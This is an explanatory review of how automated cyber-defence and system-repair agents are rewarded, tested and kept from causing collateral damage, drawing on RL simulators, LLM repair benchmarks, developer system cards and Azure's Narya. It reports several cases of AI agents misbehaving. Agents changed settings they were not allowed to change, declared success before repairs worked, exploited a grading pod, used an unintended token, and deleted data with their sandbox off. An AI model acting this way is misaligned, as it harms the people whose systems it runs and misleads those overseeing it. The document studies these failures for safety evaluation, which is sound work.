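Restoring a machine takes it out of service for one step and carries a 1-point penalty, the same as leaving a server compromised for one step or a user machine for ten. If the attacker would otherwise hold a server for another 20 steps, restoring it saves up to 20 points, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a compromise is above 5 per cent. For a user machine, restoring saves only 2 points over the same period, and the threshold is 50 per cent. With fewer than ten steps left, the penalty for restoring a user machine always exceeds the saving. These thresholds leave out the attacker's chance to spread, which is the main reason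 to protect user machines.

The reward applies the same penalty to each step of downtime on any machine, so the agent loses no more reward for restoring the operational server than for restoring an employee's laptop. Removing malware carries no penalty, although killing a process can interrupt someone's work. The penalty can't be converted into dollars per minute because a step has no fixed length. Hicks and colleagues note that real defensive actions take from seconds to many minutes and can overlap, and recommend that simulators represent this.

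### Removing the charge

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether detailed rewards like this one produce good defenders. They trained agents on a faster, corrected version of CAGE 2 with the default reward and with three simpler ones, none of which penalises restoring a machine. The first gives a point for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user section, the second subtracts a point when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and the third does both.

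The researchers needed a measure that did not depend on the reward, so they counted compromised machines directly. Their count includes machines that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within the same step, which ordinary scoring does not count. They trained 25 agents on each reward and tested each agent in 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

| | Default reward | Point for a clean network | Point for a clean network, charge for disruption of the server | Charge for disruption of the server only |
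|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 |
| The same, worst 5 per cent | 2.02 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 |
| Restores per run | 86 | 66 | 75 | 29 |
| Restores of user machines | 16 | 63 | 63 | 7 |
| Restores of the operational server | 12 | 0.4 | 7 | 17 |
| Successful disruptions of the server per run | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 |

Agents penalised for each restore restored machines more often than agents that had no such penalty and were rewarded for a clean network. When scored on the default reward, the penalised agents lost about 99 points per run, of which their own restores would account for about 86. Bates and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged agents from restoring user machines, so the attacker kept its foothold there and the defender had to restore enterprise machines repeatedly. The penalty was meant to limit disruption but seems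 to have shifted it to machines where it would do more harm.

The simpler rewards, however, protected the operational server much less well. Attackers disrupted it about nine times as often under the clean-network reward as under the default, and about 85 times as often under the combined reward. The worst 5 per cent of results were also worse. A company that cares mainly about the operational server would be better served by agents trained on the default reward. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in an appendix and suggest that better tuning might fix it. They used standard training settings throughout, so some of the differences may reflect how well each reward suits those settings.

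They also ran tests in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines. The advantage of simple rewards was much larger there. Agents given the combined reward left an average of 2.0 machines compromised, compared with 6.3 for agents that lost a point per compromised machine.

Bates and colleagues say that simple rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for those actions. In the Yawning Titan simulator, this depended on whether the attacker or the defender moved first. When the attacker moved first, agents rewarded for keeping the network clean restored a machine in all 100 steps. When the defender did, they set decoys in 99 steps and restored a machine less than once on average. Neither action carried a penalty, so the agents used whichever kept the network clean. Such a reward is therefore not a reliable way to limit downtime.

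The Yawning Titan results also come close to testing the effect of the action penalties themselves. One group of agents lost points only for compromised machines, while another also lost half a point per restore, a quarter of a point per decoy and a tenth of a point for doing nothing.

| Who moves first | Restores per run, free | Restores per run, charged | Compromised machines, free | Compromised machines, charged |
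|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 88 | 81 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Defender | 60 | 41 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Random order | 89 | 81 | 11.8 | 13.2 |

The penalties reduced restores by between a tenth and a third, but left an average of 1 to 1.5 more machines compromised. This trade-off is expected. Because three penalties changed at once, the results don't isolate the effect of penalising restores.

Hicks and colleagues recommend simple rewards as good practice, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because Bates and Hicks co-wrote both papers and the recommendation cites their work. The approach also depends on the network starting out clean, so that the agent earns the reward often enough to learn from it.

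### Changing priorities after training

A company's priorities can change during an attack, and retraining a defence agent takes too long to help. Mujtaba and colleagues studied how to redirect an agent already trained to defend CAGE 2. Their modified network had 16 machines, with three critical servers for logins, data and the website. They removed these servers from the reward, so ordinary training gave an agent no incentive to protect them.

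Their method combines two sets of probabilities for the next action:

probability = (1 − α) × trained agent's probability + α × priority-based probability

The second set favours actions that protect the critical servers. When α is 0, the trained agent alone decides, and when α is 1, the priorities alone decide. In the adaptive version, α switches to 1 when the attacker has hit a critical server and returns to 0 afterwards. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a bonus for protecting the servers, weighted by λ. They trained five agents per method and tested each in 100 runs.

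These are the results when the priority was availability, against an attacker who targeted the critical servers:

| Method | Original reward, 16 machines | Damage to critical servers | Original reward, 46 machines | Damage to critical servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary trained agent | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| α = 0.5 | −1,947 | 0.15 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
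| α = 1 | −5,492 | 0.09 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive α | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Bonus in training, λ = 3 | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

On the small network, training with a bonus was better than the adaptive method on both measures. On the larger network, it mostly failed to protect the critical servers, perhaps because the agent received the bonus too rarely to learn from it. The adaptive method protected them at both sizes without retraining.

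When the priority was availability on the larger network, the adaptive method scored worse on the original reward than a defender that only monitored, so Mujtaba and colleagues are too generous in calling it a balanced and practical solution. Restores can't explain the difference of almost 2,900 points, since a run has 400 steps and each restore subtracts 1 point. Most of the extra loss must therefore have come from the attacker, which presumably spent more time on other machines once the agent had driven it off the critical servers. The adaptive agent did much better when the priority was confidentiality, scoring −3,264 on the larger network, which was below the ordinary agent but far above the one that only monitored.

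"Availability" here also has a narrower meaning than a customer would expect, because the damage score counts only what the attacker does. An agent gets credit for availability when it restores a compromised server, even though the restore takes that server offline. The study therefore shows that an operator can change which servers an agent protects without retraining it, but not that an operator can change how much weight the agent gives to downtime it causes.

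### Charges that depend on the attack

A fixed charge treats a restore the same way whether the attacker is looking around or already stealing data. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, estimate how far an attack has progressed and weight the reward accordingly:

reward = α × security − β × 0.1 × cost of action

Here α and β are weights that vary with the stage. The security score is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if it stays where it is and 0 if it advances. The paper gives costs for 29 actions, including 0.20 for blocking an address, 0.30 for locking an account, 0.80 for isolating a machine and 0.90 for rolling one back to a snapshot.

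Phan and colleagues say that β, the weight on disruption, should fall in later stages so that the agent can respond more aggressively. But the values they list rise, from 0.5 when the attacker is scouting the network to 2.0 when it is stealing data. The security weight α rises roughly in proportion, so the ratio of β to α stays between 0.88 and 1.07 throughout an attack. If the ratio is taken as 1 and only the next step is considered, isolation is worthwhile when it has at least a 16 per cent chance of driving back an attacker that would otherwise have stayed put.

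When there is no attack, β is zero. The designers intend the agent to do only basic monitoring then, but the estimate of the attack stage can be wrong. If β follows the true stage, as the security score does, the agent receives no penalty for isolating a healthy machine when there is no attack, which is when a company would most want to penalise it.

On a test network of six virtual machines, DeepStage kept attackers from reaching the late stages in 84.7 per cent of runs. A version with both weights fixed at 1 did so in 76.7 per cent. Since the ratio between the weights barely changes during an attack, the improvement probably has little to do with a lower relative penalty for disruption in late stages. It may come from making late stages count for more overall, or from removing the penalty in quiet periods. Phan and colleagues say that the fixed-weight version took redundant actions in low-risk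 stages, but they don't report how many actions either version took.

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses a reward that directly penalises needless isolation. The agent loses 1 point immediately for isolating any machine, 0.1 for each further step, and another 10 if the machine is clean. Blocking the attacker's move to another machine earns 15 points and avoids a loss of 10. If an isolation would block one such move, it is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the machine is compromised is above about 31 per cent, ignoring the recurring penalty.

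The recurring penalties reach their cap of 1.5 points per step when the agent has isolated 15 machines. The smallest network in the study has 15 machines, but the largest has 1,010. On the largest network, the agent loses no more points per step for keeping 100 machines offline than for keeping 15 offline.

In this system, a planner chooses which part of the network to defend, and an executor then decides whether to isolate a machine, place a decoy or do nothing. When the language model Llama-3.3-70B did both jobs on the largest network, the attacker moved to another machine in 1 per cent of steps and never achieved its final goal. When agents trained by reinforcement learning did both jobs, the attacker moved in 18 per cent of steps and achieved its goal in 15 per cent.

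The language model was not trained on the reward, and Doppalapudi and colleagues report neither its total reward nor how many machines it isolated. An agent that isolated as many machines as possible could also do well on their measures, and on the smallest network it could isolate every machine in 15 of the 100 steps. The study used one random seed for its 20 runs, so it doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

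### From a simulator to a cyber range

A cyber range is a practice network of virtual machines running real operating systems and software. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and tested them on a range with 37 machines. An automated attacker had two hours, about the time it needed to reach its goals unopposed. The agents could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. They had to keep the attacker out of machines while limiting the loss of availability caused by their own actions.

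On the range, the agents relied on alerts from monitoring software that applied detection rules, including hundreds of public ones, to real logs. Programs acting as employees did ordinary work on the machines, so some alerts were unrelated to the attack. Attackers, users and defenders also didn't take turns. In Bates and colleagues' simulations, merely randomising the order of moves made the defenders perform much worse. Agents on the combined reward left an average of 4.5 machines compromised when the order was random, compared with 0.9 when the attacker always moved first.

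Some of what the agents learned carried over. One trained agent consistently had a lower combined cost than a hand-written rule, and it stopped the attacker from completing its attack. The rule also blocked the attacker effectively, but its availability cost was high because it responded to every alert. Five people with experience of analysing logs had the lowest overall costs and handled false alarms better than all the automated agents. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the method has potential but needs much more work before it is practical.

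The weakness with false alarms matters most for collateral cost, but many tests could not have revealed it. Nyberg and colleagues found that earlier studies of trained agents on real software used fewer than ten machines, and that one of them had no users except the attacker and didn't mention false alarms. Their own test is much more demanding, but it covers one network design and only five people.

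DeepStage's agent trained on virtual machines rather than a simplified simulator. Training took 2,000 runs of at least 50 steps, with each step representing five minutes. That would take almost a year in real time, so the researchers presumably compressed time. A British defence programme tried to move an agent from a simulator to real machines. According to Hicks and colleagues, the effort had some success but required a great deal of engineering.

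Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how faithfully the simulation copies the network, its users and its attackers, and how the designers represent the defender's job as observations, actions, timing and rewards. For instance, some simulators show the defender which machines are compromised, which no monitoring tool can do reliably. The second part also includes the penalties for disruption, so a defender trained on a perfect copy of a company's network would still perform badly if the penalty for restoring the payment server were wrong.

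### Where the numbers come from

The designers mostly chose the numbers by judgement. Bates and colleagues call Yawning Titan's values arbitrary and say that its makers don't clearly justify their size. Bates and colleagues set their own penalty for decoys by reasoning only that a decoy disrupts less than a restore. Phan and colleagues call their penalties "normalized operational impact" but don't explain how they measured it. Mujtaba and colleagues took their weights for different kinds of damage from earlier work and assumed that all three critical servers were equally valuable. They say that the right values depend on the application.

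The relative penalties for actions also differ between simulations. In Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating a machine is ten times the penalty for restoring one, while in DeepStage isolation carries a slightly smaller penalty than rolling a machine back. The difference may be justified, since a rollback can lose data and an isolation can last for days, but neither set of penalties comes with an estimate of how long the machine would be down or who would be using it.

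Changing the penalty for restoring a server can change which agent scores best. When scored on the default CAGE 2 reward, agents trained on that reward lost an average of 99 points per run, while agents trained on the clean-network reward lost 137. Suppose the penalty for restoring the operational server were 10 points instead of 1, because customers depend on it. If the agents behaved as before, the default agents would lose about 206 points and the clean-network agents about 140. Agents trained with the higher penalty would probably restore the server less often, but none of these studies retrained agents across a range of restore penalties in CAGE 2.

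### Counting needless actions

Needless actions can go entirely undetected when agents are judged by a single score. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues describe the agents that restored a machine in every step as optimal when the attacker moves first. The attacker does nothing in a tenth of steps, and the agents had already undone every earlier compromise, so about ten of the 100 restores in each run were needless. These restores did not affect the score because restoring carried no penalty.

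Bates and colleagues report how often the agents in CAGE 2 restored each kind of machine. This is more informative than a total reward, but it doesn't show how many of the restored machines were clean. Doppalapudi and colleagues penalise agents for isolating clean machines but don't report how often this happened. Mujtaba and colleagues count how often an agent chose an action that suited its priority, but such an action may not have been necessary.

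Hicks and colleagues advise researchers to examine where in the network an agent acts and how often it takes each action, as well as its reward. Researchers could also easily count actions against clean machines, because a simulator always records which machines the attacker held.

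## Experiments with language-model agents that repair systems

The trained defenders in simulated networks choose from a fixed list of actions, but a language-model agent can type nearly any command. Researchers therefore test these agents on running copies of real software. They start an application, break something in it, and give the agent logs, performance measurements and a command line. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program checks the result. Most of these tests use Kubernetes, a popular system that runs an application as many small units called pods and restarts any that fail.

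### What counts as a successful repair

Experiments usually start from AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of test problems from 2025. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares how such tests score repairs. In AIOpsLab a repair succeeds if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench it succeeds if the original alert clears. Neither checks for new damage, so an agent could empty a corrupted table to get a service running again and still pass.

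*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a repair succeeds only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Its 90 problems include disk errors and overloads that persist after the original cause has gone. An agent called STRATUS had the best result, repairing 78.5 per cent of the faults with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 40.4 per cent with the weaker model Kimi K2.5. On the 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3 per cent. According to Fu and colleagues, however, SREGym doesn't check for collateral damage either.

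Clark and colleagues also ran the tests with harmless disturbances in the background, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even when it was one of these disturbances. In several cases they had already found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it. The success rate of STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code's hardly changed. On a production system, any attempt to repair a harmless disturbance would be needless, but SREGym scores only whether the agent eventually repaired the real fault.

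Agents also repaired between 22 and 62 per cent of the faults they had misdiagnosed, either by applying a familiar remedy or by trying one change after another. Without the background disturbances, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts do no harm in a test, but each one could interrupt service to customers on a live system.

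Fu and colleagues' own test, Incident-Arena, checks for this kind of harm more thoroughly. Its 20 tasks use an online-shop system, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. After the agent finishes, a program sends new traffic to the application and measures errors and delays. It restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair lasts. It then checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. An agent that empties a queue or switches off traffic to silence an alert fails.

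DBA-Bench tests database repairs and also checks for collateral damage. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of its scenarios, while the best automated system did so for 17.9 per cent.

| Test | A repair succeeds if | Checks for new damage | Strongest agent tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running | No | 69% (STRATUS with GPT-4o, 2025) |
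| ITBench | The alert clears | No | 50% (STRATUS with GPT-4o, 2025) |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No | 78.5% (STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6) |
| DBA-Bench | The database works and nothing else suffered | Yes | 17.9% |
| Incident-Arena | The service recovers, the repair lasts and nothing else suffered | Yes | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scores come from different models and different faults, so they don't show how much harder a test becomes when it checks for damage.

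These tests reveal even less about needless actions. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab is the only live-system test with cases where the right answer is to change nothing, and only some of its tasks include them. ORCA-bench has 195 such cases, but its agents diagnose recorded data and cannot change anything.

### Agents that damage a correct repair

Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials across ten models. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of its trials on average across its reasoning settings, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent. Letting models reason for longer helped little. Among the eight models with five settings, the cost more than doubled from the lowest setting to the highest, while the pass rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

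The agent made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials failed. In about half of the failures, the agent reported success before the service had recovered. In 329 others, it failed a safety check, most often because it moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. Some agents set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far. Agents passed 70 per cent of the time when they stopped making changes after the full fix and 53 per cent when they continued, though harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

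In 448 trials (about 15 per cent), agents changed a setting that the task did not allow them to change. Most of these changes were outside the part of the system with the fault, and 51 affected protected settings on the database server. Such changes accounted for a quarter to a third of the failures of five models, including Claude Fable 5.1, but only about a tenth for GPT-6 Astra. A test that checked only whether the fault was fixed might have passed some of these trials.

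*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that change network settings, looked for damage to other customers on the same network. Agents succeeded more often when they had higher-level commands, but the rate of collateral damage did not change. Agents that got stuck abandoned the task instead of disrupting other customers, and the network kept each customer's traffic separate in any case. The pilot had 4 to 20 runs per condition, too few to detect rare damage.

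### How STRATUS tries to avoid making things worse

Most of these tests look for damage after it has happened, whereas *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent it. It uses four agents, one each to detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read from the system.

STRATUS measures how bad a failure is with a weighted sum:

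severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and if the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

Each repair attempt is a transaction, meaning that either all of its commands take effect or none do. The repair agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different plan. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression.

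In one example, the agent moves work off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the agent keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

STRATUS saves to a stack the earlier state of each Kubernetes resource it changes, so that its undo agent can reverse the changes, starting with the most recent. In Kubernetes, operators describe the state they want and the software works out how to reach it, so restoring an old description is often enough. STRATUS rejects or replaces destructive commands that it cannot undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

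If severity is b when the failure is detected, it never exceeds b between transactions. This is because reading from the system doesn't change severity, a transaction that the agent keeps cannot raise it, and undoing a transaction returns severity to its earlier value.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that the number of commands in a transaction is limited. STRATUS enforces the one-at-a-time rule on its own agents, but in a real incident, engineers and other automated tools may be changing the same system.

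The proof also assumes that only an agent changes the system. But a real fault can get worse while the agent is reading logs. A rush of customers could also raise severity during a good repair, and STRATUS would then undo the repair.

Because severity is a sum, a repair can fix old damage and cause new damage without breaking the rule. Suppose an alert counts as 1 point and a broken service commitment as 3. A repair that clears five alerts but breaks one commitment lowers severity by 2 points, so STRATUS keeps it, even though some customers have lost a service that was working. Lost data counts towards severity only if it triggers something in the formula, such as an alert.

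Severity can also rise during a transaction. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate severity values hidden, but they are hidden only from the other agents. Customers would still experience the rise from 15 to 30 in the faulty-program example.

A repair can appear to work when the transaction ends but fail later. In Incident-Arena, 782 of the 1,948 failures involved a change that was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. STRATUS would keep such a repair if severity was no higher at the end of the transaction than at the start.

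### Results with and without undo

With GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. Chen and colleagues also tested versions without some of its features:

| Version | Faults repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. This suggests that failed repairs leave a system harder to repair, though the evidence comes from 13 problems and a model from 2024. Retries can also interrupt service, which the guarantee does not cover. More than 30 per cent of problems needed at least five retries, and five failed attempts would add five minutes of outage if each interrupted service for a minute.

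On ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults (50 per cent), while ITBench's own agent succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time. But in eight problems, STRATUS restarted the failing pods one by one, which worked because a restart cleared the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that remains after a restart.

Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built STRATUS, attribute its top repair score in SREGym to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6 per cent of the same faults with the same model, three percentage points below STRATUS. With background disturbances, Claude Code repaired 76.3 per cent and STRATUS 61.1 per cent. The ability to undo may therefore matter less for completing a repair when the model is stronger. It could still matter a great deal for limiting the damage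 from failed repairs, which SREGym doesn't measure.

### A payment that undo cannot recall

Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or the outside world. Suppose a payment company owes 200 customers a refund of $50 each, and the program that sends refunds has stopped. An agent changes the program's settings and restarts it. The program sends 120 refunds, marks them as paid and crashes. Severity rises, so the agent undoes everything. The company's systems return exactly to their earlier state, with all 200 refunds marked as unpaid, including the 120 already sent.

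The agent's next plan works, and the program sends 200 refunds. Every alert clears, but 120 customers have now received $50 twice, which costs the company $6,000. The undo caused this loss by erasing the record of the first 120 payments. With that record, the second attempt would have sent only the other 80. The company can ask for its money back, but if a third of those customers don't return it, the company loses $2,000 as well as the time its staff spend asking.

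One precaution is to give each refund a permanent reference number so that the bank can reject repeats. Another is to check what happened before trying again. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents recover when they may not know whether an action took effect. In one set of 960 trials, agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect 40 times. Under a more careful method, the agent first looks for evidence of the earlier action. In a task to redirect cloud traffic, for example, it checks whether the new route exists and doesn't repeat the command if it does. If the agent lacks permission to check, as in a task to renew a customer's service contract, it stops.

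An agent could delete the only copy of last month's transactions to make room on a full disk. The disk alert would clear, severity would fall, and the agent would keep the change if it followed only the severity rule. STRATUS can prevent this only if its rules identify the command as destructive before it runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive commands.

### Developers' tests of destructive behaviour

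OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models delete or overwrite things without permission. They publish results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Each company designs the tests, runs them on its own models and chooses what to publish, so the results deserve more caution than independent ones.

OpenAI's first system card for its coding agent Codex listed accidental destruction of a remote database as a risk if the agent had network access. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits while working. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

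OpenAI then measured how well its models preserved a user's changes and avoided destructive actions. The score was 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The last gain is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the new training probably helped. But the test closely resembles the training, and a model that has learned to preserve a user's edits may still delete a cloud server. If the score is the share of cases the model handled safely, GPT-5.3-Codex still failed about one in eight.

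*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post, says that OpenAI's June system card for GPT-5.6 classed unauthorised destructive actions as "severity-3 misalignment". Users then reported real deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the post says the agent's protective sandbox was switched off in every case. nocode.tech quotes the card's explanation that the model was too eager to finish its task and tended to assume "that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

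Anthropic built one of its tests from real internal sessions in which a model had deleted files, stopped jobs or forced changes to a code repository without permission, according to *Claude Code*, a page of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive action and had both Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 continue from there. Another language model judged whether each model's next action was destructive.

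The temptation in this test is realistic, but the results are easy to misread because of how Anthropic selected the sessions. Suppose a model acts destructively in one of every ten similar situations. If researchers collect 100 sessions in which it did so and rerun the same model from the same points, it will act destructively in only about 10 of them, even though it hasn't improved. A fair comparison therefore has to run both models from the same points, as Anthropic did. The sessions also have to come from both models, as Anthropic's did, because a set drawn only from one model's failures would make that model look worse.

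Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. In its assessment of Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the company says the model still sometimes takes such actions when pursuing a user's goals. A lower rate of destructive actions doesn't guarantee less damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same third-party notes, describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time but also its greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. For example, if destructive actions become half as common but three times as damaging, the expected loss rises by 50%.

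### The agent that deleted its mail set-up

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had e-mail, chat and command-line access on isolated machines. According to the paper's summary of its first case, an agent disabled its e-mail program to protect a secret, which the paper calls a disproportionate response. In the detailed account, people played a larger part in the decision than the summary suggests.

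The agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, told it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the e-mail containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mails and suggested partial solutions, but Natalie kept pressing. Ash then mentioned that it could reset the whole account. Natalie asked for the reset, but Ash kept looking for alternatives and called the reset a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, Ash asked again, and she approved it again. Ash then deleted its local mail set-up and claimed that the secret was gone.

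The reset affected only Ash's own machine, so Chris could still see the e-mail on the mail provider's website. He also had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Because the reset caused this extra work and prevented none of the harm, no level of certainty could have justified it as containment. Asking Natalie to change the password would have worked better and disrupted nothing.

Shapira and colleagues say that Ash lacked common sense and chose an extreme measure. That is a fair criticism of the reset, but Ash did ask for approval first. It asked the wrong person, who wanted the deletion and would lose nothing by it. A rule that an agent must ask first doesn't help unless it also specifies whose approval counts. This is a single case that researchers deliberately tried to provoke, and Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often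 they do.

### What a test system lacks

Most of the evidence about repair agents comes from systems that nobody depends on. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, finds evidence that repair scripts written by language models are correct as scripts, but no evidence that they are safe in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

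The chat service in Incident-Arena has 47 pods and 45 services, which is large for a test, but its builders know how these depend on one another. A company may not know that an old server still handles its nightly billing run until an agent restarts it. A test can check only the dependencies that its designers thought to include, so an agent can pass every check and still break something on a real network.

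Simulated traffic also doesn't capture how failures affect real users. A traffic generator can count failed requests, but a failed request in a test doesn't send a customer to a competitor or stop a shop from taking payments. Two repairs with the same error rate can therefore receive the same score even if one would interrupt payroll and the other a rarely read page.

Permissions are the hardest part to reproduce in a test. Incident-Arena gives agents narrow access and checks their changes against a list, whereas the agent at PocketOS found a powerful token that nobody had meant it to use. Real instructions are also often vague about limits. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with incomplete instructions exceeded their authority in 56 to 68 per cent of runs. Test builders can also misjudge what an agent can reach. In an earlier version of one Incident-Arena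 task, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own code in the pod that graded its work.

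## Measurements from automated repair and containment in operation

In June 2019 Microsoft started using a system called Narya on its Azure cloud, where each physical server (a node) runs many virtual machines rented by customers. Narya predicts which nodes will fail, acts before they do, and counts how many of these virtual machines its own actions interrupt. It is older than language-model agents and chooses from a short list of actions, but its results come from machines that customers were using, which is rare in research on agents.

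### How Narya compares repairs

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a node that Microsoft's software gave a 70 per cent chance of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and 31 hours later the node crashed and took 17 virtual machines offline. Failed checks and a failed restart then took 74 minutes before Azure recreated the machines on another node.

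Microsoft's previous policy treated all predicted node failures alike. Azure stopped placing new virtual machines on the node and tried to move the existing ones by live migration, which keeps them running except for a brief pause. After seven days it forced off any that remained, which interrupted them, and sent the node for repair. Those interruptions were needless if the node was healthy.

Narya instead tests its responses on live nodes. It predicts failures from disk, memory, processor and operating system signals, using 51 hand-written rules and a machine-learning model. For each kind of warning, it runs an A/B test that randomly assigns affected nodes to different responses, which may include doing nothing. If a node triggers the same warning again, it gets the same response. Once one response leads to significantly fewer interruptions than the others, Narya uses it on every node with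 that warning.

The count includes interruptions on the original node and on any node that received its virtual machines, so interruptions still count if a response moves a customer from one failing node to another. Counting starts when Narya decides on a response, not when the response begins. Otherwise, interruptions during the delay would be left out, and a slow response would look better than a fast one.

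These tests took 12 to 140 days to reach a conclusion, and until then many nodes got the worse response. Narya can reduce the number of nodes that do by using a bandit algorithm, which shifts nodes towards the better response as evidence comes in. If the results so far give migration an 80 per cent chance of being best, about 80 per cent of nodes get migration. Levy and colleagues estimate that using the bandit instead of A/B tests would have cut interruptions by 14.4 per cent over two months.

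The bandit also keeps trying each response on 5 to 10 per cent of nodes, in case conditions change. For one disk warning, doing nothing looked slightly better in January 2020, but by late March migration was consistently better, and Microsoft never found out what had changed.

### What the experiments found

Microsoft estimated that in March 2020 Narya caused or allowed 26 per cent fewer interruptions than the old policy would have. The reduction would have been 35 per cent if Narya had used the best response to each warning from the start. Both percentages cover only Azure interruptions from the hardware faults that Narya handles.

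About 79 per cent of Narya's warnings were correct, and it predicted about half of the failures it was meant to catch. One wrong warning in five is tolerable when the response is live migration, because a needless migration usually causes only a pause for the customer, but it would be too many if the response were to delete something.

After an error called Blobcache, the old policy forced the remaining virtual machines off the node at the end of the week. In one experiment, Narya tested returning the node to normal service instead. When Microsoft adopted that change everywhere, interruptions associated with the error fell by half, so the old policy, rather than the fault, had apparently caused roughly half of them.

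Engineers' expectations were sometimes wrong. In past data, 85 per cent of nodes with a certain disk-controller warning had failed within a week, so migrating their virtual machines looked certain to help. At first it made little difference, because most of the machines couldn't move before the node failed or the disk became too damaged. After more than four months the test showed a saving of about 28 per cent, mainly because Azure had stopped placing new virtual machines on nodes that kept failing. Engineers then tried a "soft reboot", which restarts a node's operating system while preserving its virtual machines. It had worked in a few offline tests but failed all 51 times on live nodes, because they did not meet its preconditions.

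Narya's measure counts interruptions but not how long they last, so an hour offline counts the same as a short reboot. Levy and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that long outages had become rare on Azure and that frequent interruptions annoy customers more than a single long one, though a payment company would probably disagree. Because the measure also missed some harm to customers, Microsoft had to start monitoring support tickets to find it, and people still review the results.

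Few companies could copy the method, because few have enough nodes to produce hundreds of similar warnings, as Azure does. The payment company, for example, has only one payment server. Assigning responses at random is also acceptable only because every response on the list is fairly mild. A cloud provider could not include a response as destructive as deleting a customer's database.

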